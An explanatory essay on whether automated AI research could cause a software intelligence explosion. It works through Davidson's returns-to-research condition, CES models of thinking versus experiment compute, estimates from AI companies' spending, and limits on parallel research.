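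Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the loop with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued forever, the doublings would take eight months in total, and efficiency would then be infinite.

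### The condition when research needs only thinking

The dividing line is a doubling that takes exactly twice as much work as the one before. To express this with Davidson's returns to research, r, let S be the efficiency of software and R the total research so far, both starting at 1:

S = R^r

With fixed chips and fully automated research, the amount of research per year is proportional to S. The growth rate of R is therefore proportional to

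S / R = R^(r−1)

This rises over time if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. Since S always grows r times as fast as R, software progress accelerates under the same condition. The formula also gives the length of each doubling relative to the last, which is 2^(1/r − 1):

| Returns to research, r | Work for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
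| 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 1.7 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.63 |

However high r is, each doubling takes more than half as long as the one before. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson therefore says that a software explosion wouldn't guarantee a fast takeoff by every measure, although it would shorten the transition to full automation and could greatly improve software in the months afterwards. Progress can also be fast without accelerating. At r = 0.7, if the first doubling takes a month, software still improves about 30-fold within a year.

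Duplicated effort makes less difference than one might expect. If duplication means that research input grows only as the number of researchers raised to the power λ, the condition becomes r·λ > 1. But we can estimate only the product r·λ from past data on researchers and progress, so anyone who assumes a lower λ has to assume a higher r to match the same history.

An explosion also has to end, because r falls steadily toward zero as software approaches its physical limits. If r is still at the FTM's default of 1.25 when AI takes over research, and the limit is twelve tenfold improvements away, r falls to 1 after a 250-fold improvement. Acceleration ends by that point.

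Whether r starts above 1 is uncertain. Forethought collects estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data efficiency of learning by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

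Forethought gives the image-recognition estimate more weight than the other four from Epoch AI, then raises it for two reasons. Better ways of using a finished system multiply the gains from better training, and measures of efficiency don't capture new abilities. Each could raise the estimate by up to a factor of two, which leads to a best guess of 1 to 4. Forethought then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing computing power for experiments, which researchers in this scenario would lack.

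### Adding experiments

That last correction is the same as giving experiments half the weight in research. Let E be the physical compute for experiments, β its weight, and T the cognitive labor of the researchers, with E and T both starting at 1. If the two combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, research input is

I = E^β · T^(1−β)

With E fixed and AI doing all the thinking, T is proportional to S and research input to S^(1−β). Repeating the derivation gives a growth rate proportional to R^(r(1−β) − 1), so progress accelerates only if

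r(1−β) > 1

Capital weakens the loop in hardware research in the same way. Experiments could have a weight of at most 0.2 at r = 1.25, and just under one half at r = 2. Forethought's range of 1 to 4 becomes 0.5 to 2 when β is 0.5.

The value of r in this condition has to be estimated from data on both researchers and experiment compute. Suppose the number of researchers grew 20% a year, experiment compute 100% and software efficiency 50%. Counting only researchers gives r = 50/20 = 2.5. With β at 0.5, research input grew 60%, so r is 50/60 = 0.83 and r(1−β) is 0.42, well below 1. Multiplying the original 2.5 by 1−β would give 1.25, which is wrongly above 1. These growth rates are invented, but experiment compute has grown much faster than research staff, so the true correction could be larger than Forethought's.

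If thinking and experiments are complements, acceleration can't last at all. The CES version is

I = [ β·E^ρ + (1−β)·T^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

Fixed experiment compute therefore caps research input, just as fixed capital caps output. Research input can rise to at most β^(1/ρ) times its starting level. With β = 0.5, that is 32 times for ρ = −0.2 but only 4 times for ρ = −0.5. Near the cap, research input per year is almost constant, but each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last, so progress slows.

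Acceleration stops well before research reaches the cap. A 1% rise in efficiency raises research input by a percentage equal to cognitive labor's share of the CES sum, and progress accelerates only while r times that share is above 1. With β = 0.5, this means that r has to exceed 1 + T^(−ρ). The table compares the pace of research with the r that acceleration requires:

| Cognitive labor, T | Research input at ρ = 0 | At ρ = −0.2 | At ρ = −0.5 | r needed at ρ = 0 | At ρ = −0.2 | At ρ = −0.5 |
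|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.5 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 3.8 | 2 | 5 | 33 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 11 | 317 |

In his 2023 summary, Davidson expected AI that can do all cognitive tasks to lead to superintelligence in less than a year, mainly because it would multiply software research effort more than tenfold. An increase that large would be impossible with β at 0.5 and ρ at −0.5, but lowering β to 0.3 and leaving ρ unchanged would put the cap at 11, just enough to allow it.

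A developer could raise the cap a little by moving chips from running AI researchers to running experiments, since better algorithms let the same number of researchers run on fewer chips. But if half the chips already run experiments, this can at most double E.

### Davidson's case that compute limits bind late

Davidson answers this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He was responding to Epoch AI, which had cited Oberfield and Raval's estimate that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in American manufacturing is 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI argued that this value would be enough to end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

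Davidson wasn't sure how Epoch AI had arrived at this and reconstructed it from the cap, which is about 6 at ρ = −0.4. The condition for acceleration may explain it better. With β = 0.5 and r = 3, progress stops accelerating once cognitive labor has grown 5.7-fold, which is less than tenfold.

Part of his reply is that estimates from manufacturing reveal little about AI research. They are hard to get right even for factories, and they come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two. An explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the CES function over such a range. This is a good reason to be uncertain about ρ, but it doesn't show which way the estimates are wrong.

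Davidson has two reasons to think they are too low. One is that substitution gets easier with time. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that a sudden increase in labor runs into a shortage of equipment at first, but people later invent ways of working that use the extra labor well, so the long-run production function is close to Cobb-Douglas. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks instead of decades. But finding a new way to do AI research may take experiments, which don't run faster just because the researchers think faster. Equipment also accumulated during the decades in which economies looked Cobb-Douglas, whereas here the number of chips is fixed.

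The other reason is that factory data measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. A survey of eight AI researchers asked how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, and the CES formula can count a smarter researcher as several ordinary ones, in which case the cap still applies. Smarter researchers would raise the cap only if they learned more from each experiment. Davidson expects that they would, by designing better experiments, making fewer bugs and stopping runs once the result is clear.

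He bases his estimate of ρ mostly on how high he thinks the cap is. He imagines that a lab receives trillions of superintelligent researchers today and considers how much faster its algorithms could improve. A cap below ten times the current pace seems implausible to him, and one below thirty somewhat implausible. At β = 0.5 these caps correspond to ρ of about −0.3 and −0.2, so he concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He had talked to AI researchers about what a lab could do with unlimited thinking, but the figures are still intuitions, and he says a skeptic could reasonably accept a low cap. The ρ implied by a given cap also depends on β. With β at 0.3, a cap of 11 corresponds to ρ = −0.5, so someone could share his intuition about a tenfold speed-up and still think the inputs are strong complements.

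Davidson adds that AI can improve by several routes, such as small experiments, better use of finished systems, or data that AI systems produce for each other. Developers need only one route that doesn't depend heavily on compute. This weakens the case for a hard cap, but developers may run out of ideas sooner on a route that uses few experiments, which would show up as a low r instead of a low ρ.

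In a thought experiment that Davidson credits to Greenblatt, infinitely many AI researchers work through the arithmetic of an experiment in their heads, so thinking replaces compute altogether. This seems to answer the objection, but Davidson knows it isn't practical. With fixed chips it also fails in principle, because the researchers run on chips too, and imagining an experiment would take far more computation than running it.

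He therefore concludes that compute limits would matter little while cognitive labor is up to a thousand times the human contribution, and a great deal once it exceeds a hundred thousand times. The table above partly supports this. At ρ = −0.2, research is a third as fast as under Cobb-Douglas after a thousandfold increase, and a sixteenth as fast after a hundred thousandfold increase. But his conclusion is about the pace of research, and the condition for acceleration becomes harder to meet much earlier, since the required r rises from 2 to 5 over the first thousandfold increase.

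Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. For a rough calculation, suppose software efficiency is doubling every six months when AI takes over the research, in line with Forethought's estimate of the recent pace. A 100,000-fold gain in one year would then require research to run at an average of about 450 times its starting pace if r stays at 2, or about 50 times if r stays at 4. Both are above the cap of 32 at ρ = −0.2, so his scenario needs a ρ closer to zero, a higher r, a faster start or experiments that use less compute. Even research at only 20 times the starting pace would improve software about 220-fold in a year at r = 2, compared with fourfold if software kept doubling every six months.

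### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

The cap assumes that a fixed number of chips can run only a fixed number of experiments. Forethought's post disputes this. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed to train a system of a given ability, a lab can run twice as many experiments on systems of that ability. Both inputs then grow with S. Because doubling both inputs doubles research input for any value of ρ, the cap disappears and the condition goes back to r > 1.

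There is a middle case too. Suppose the number of experiments grows as S^δ, with δ between 0 and 1. If thinking and experiments are complements, the slower-growing input eventually determines the pace, so research input grows as S^δ and progress accelerates only if

r·δ > 1

At r = 2, δ has to be above 0.5, so a tenfold improvement in algorithms has to reduce the compute an experiment needs by a factor of more than about three. This condition doesn't depend on how strong the complementarity is, so someone who knew δ would need to worry much less about ρ when predicting whether acceleration can last, though ρ would still affect the pace.

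A skeptic can reply that the useful experiments are the ones close in size to the largest training run. As algorithms improve, developers use the gains to build more capable systems, and the experiments have to be run on systems of similar capability. If a lab has a third as much compute for research as it uses for its largest training run, it can run a third of a full-size experiment. Better algorithms don't change that ratio, so in this case δ is 0.

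Davidson argues that labs may not need large experiments, because they can extrapolate from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute. He also points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen sharply over ten years. Algorithmic progress didn't slow over that period, which suggests that those experiments weren't the bottleneck.

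That second answer is strong, but Forethought's earlier report mentions a possible objection. Each increase in scale may have exposed new, easy improvements that nobody had looked for at smaller scales. Researchers could then have kept up the pace with fewer large experiments, but only because the scale kept growing. With a fixed number of chips, these easy improvements would run out.

A lab could also stop making its systems more capable for a while and use better algorithms to train the same system with less and less compute. It could then run more near-frontier experiments. At first, the lab would get more AI researchers, each needing less compute, rather than smarter ones. It could later use the accumulated efficiency gains to train a more capable system. This makes it hard to believe that δ is exactly 0 for every kind of research. But experiments mostly use compute for training, while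 AI researchers mostly use it to run trained systems, so there is no particular reason to expect δ to be 1 either.

### What AI companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research compute and labor using data on four AI companies. The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. There are 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year.

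The method relies on firms keeping costs down. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a firm will use more compute per employee, and the size of the change reveals how well one replaces the other. With K for research compute, H for the number of employees, w for the wage and p for the price of compute, a CES function implies

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. Whitfill and Wu let each firm have its own constant. Their estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and labor good substitutes. Above an elasticity of 1, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of compute, and the condition for an explosion is again r > 1.

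They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, measured as research compute divided by the compute the firm uses for training. This adds training compute to the equation as another variable. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, and the cap is 1.

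An invented example with round numbers shows how one set of facts can support both results. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and research compute per employee and the size of the largest training run both grow a hundredfold:

| What the firm buys | Change in price | Change in amount per employee | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | A tenth | 100 times as much | 2 |
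| Near-frontier experiments | 10 times as high | No change | 0 |

Spending on compute per employee rises tenfold whether we treat the firm as buying compute or near-frontier experiments. In the first case, the firm has responded strongly to a lower price, which suggests that compute and labor are substitutes. In the second, it has kept buying just as many experiments at ten times the price, which suggests that it can't do without them.

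Better data would make it easier to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it to a third of training compute for every firm and year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They say this could make the near-frontier estimate badly wrong, because it assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Also, because research compute is always a third of training compute, which the equation already includes, relative prices can explain only the number of employees. The estimate of −0.10 therefore contains no direct information about how firms chose between people and experiments.

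Several other inputs are also rough. The employee numbers include sales and office staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. The labor variable also ignores differences in skill, so even a perfect estimate wouldn't address Davidson's point about smarter researchers.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in different ways:

| Version of the analysis | σ, compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
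|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The compute results vary too much to fit their description of the results as qualitatively similar throughout. Calculating prices differently gives an estimate of 0.89, which is below 1 and would again cap research, though the cap would be high, at more than 300 for β = 0.5. The estimate from 2020 onward has a standard error of 0.67, so it doesn't rule out complements either. The main result would also change if better algorithms make experiments cheaper. The true price of an experiment would then have fallen faster than the price of compute, and the same data would imply a σ between 1 and 2.58.

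Whitfill and Wu support the near-frontier version by observing that adding training compute shouldn't have changed the estimate if the simpler version were right. But the near-frontier version fits poorly with the history of AI. If σ were zero and the number of experiments constant, no lab's research input would have grown, however many people it hired, and progress should have slowed as ideas got harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the computation needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. Unless training at new scales kept supplying easy ideas, labs must have had some way to make progress without more near-frontier experiments.

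Davidson's range for ρ corresponds to an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. One of the study's two main estimates is far below that range and the other is far above it, so the study leaves his range about as plausible as it was before.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Later models differ from Davidson's CES function mainly in which inputs they combine with AI labor. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) sets values for four quantities: the initial speed-up when AI takes over research, the distance to the limits of software, the diminishing returns to parallel labor, and r. None of these is an elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments, so the model can represent a shortage of experiments only through a smaller initial speed-up or a lower r.

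*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines research tasks in a CES function with an elasticity of substitution between 0 and 1, as the FTM does, but separates two effects of better technology. A 1% improvement in technology raises the research that AI gets out of each unit of compute by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. That share keeps falling as technology improves but never reaches zero.

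In the ceiling formula for partly automated work, if the number of human researchers is fixed, the ceiling rises by μ/(1−σ)% for each 1% improvement in technology, while AI's own contribution rises by η%. Research input eventually grows at the slower of these two rates. If σ is 0.5, η is 1 and μ is 0.3, the human tasks limit that growth to 0.6% for each 1% improvement in technology, and r would have to be above 1.67 for progress to accelerate. AI that only becomes more efficient can't sustain an explosion here, because it also has to learn the tasks that people still do.

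The model deliberately leaves out experiment compute, so its conditions show when AI thinking can replace human thinking, but not whether a lab would have enough chips to test the ideas. Davidson's 2025 function includes experiments but treats all thinking as one input, which suits the period after AI has taken over every research task. A full account of the transition would need to include experiments and also model when AI thinking can replace human thinking.

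Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a single production function. They draw AI progress as a network in which each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. To find the strength of a loop, they multiply the elasticities along it. Progress in algorithms sustains its own acceleration if

direct effect of past ideas on new ideas + effect through more capable AI > 1

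Davidson's condition is a special case in which the direct effect is 1 − 1/r and the effect through AI is cognitive labor's share of research input. At r = 1.25 the direct effect is 0.2, so the condition holds only if the effect through AI exceeds 0.8. When cognitive labor is the only research input, its share is 1 and the condition holds. A shortage of people, experiments or data lowers the effect through AI, so acceleration can begin and then stop.

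An advantage of this approach is that part of it can be measured before AI can do all research. Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with an index from Epoch AI. They calculate that for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. This is below the threshold, but the gain has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon. They call the calculation tentative. Engineers' reports are also an uncertain guide to research as a whole, since faster coding helps less if researchers then have to wait for chips to run the code.

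They ask AI companies to publish, among other things, how much of their research budgets goes to people, data, experiments and running AI for research. This would help estimate the parameters of Davidson's function. If a company spends efficiently, the share that goes to experiments is an estimate of β, and changes in that share as prices move are evidence about ρ.

### Limits to working in parallel

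Even unlimited chips wouldn't remove every limit on the speed of research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, argues that only so many researchers can do useful work at once. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

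Davidson's λ already accounts for duplicated work, but it sets no limit on how fast progress can go with enough researchers. Trammell replaces this with a ceiling, making useful research equal to the research inputs or the capacity to divide up and coordinate them, whichever is smaller. This is a CES function with ρ at minus infinity. Better tools, which he calls "parallelization technology", raise that capacity. One example is software that lets a team of AI agents share a project.

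The outcome depends on how quickly this capacity grows after AI takes over research:

- If it grows at least as fast as research inputs, the usual condition for an explosion still applies.
- If it grows more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If it grows only fast enough to support steady growth, AI may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate.

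An r below 1 rules out a software explosion in Trammell's model too. An r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

He sees two sources of the limit in AI research. The first is that some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments side by side, but only something like faster chips can shorten a single experiment. Training is the clearest case, since the largest runs take months. Forethought replies that developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If algorithms become 30 times more efficient, a lab could finish its next training run in a third of the time and still give the system ten times as much effective compute. Training times would then delay an explosion but not prevent it, provided that each run can be shorter than the last.

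The second source is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they pursue different ideas, learn from each other's results and fit their work together. Copies of one AI system may be better at this than people, since they start with the same knowledge and can share code and records instantly. But they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually. He also notes that AI researchers could get better at choosing experiments, an ability called "research taste" in the AI Futures Model, another takeoff forecast. Choosing better experiments helps even if the number of researchers stays the same.

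Nobody has measured how fast parallelization technology improves, but the experiment would be fairly simple. Trammell proposes giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The point at which extra agents stop helping would show the current ceiling, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly it rises. The time would have to be short because over a long period the agents would also run out of easy ideas, which would mix the limits of teamwork with the falling returns that r already measures.
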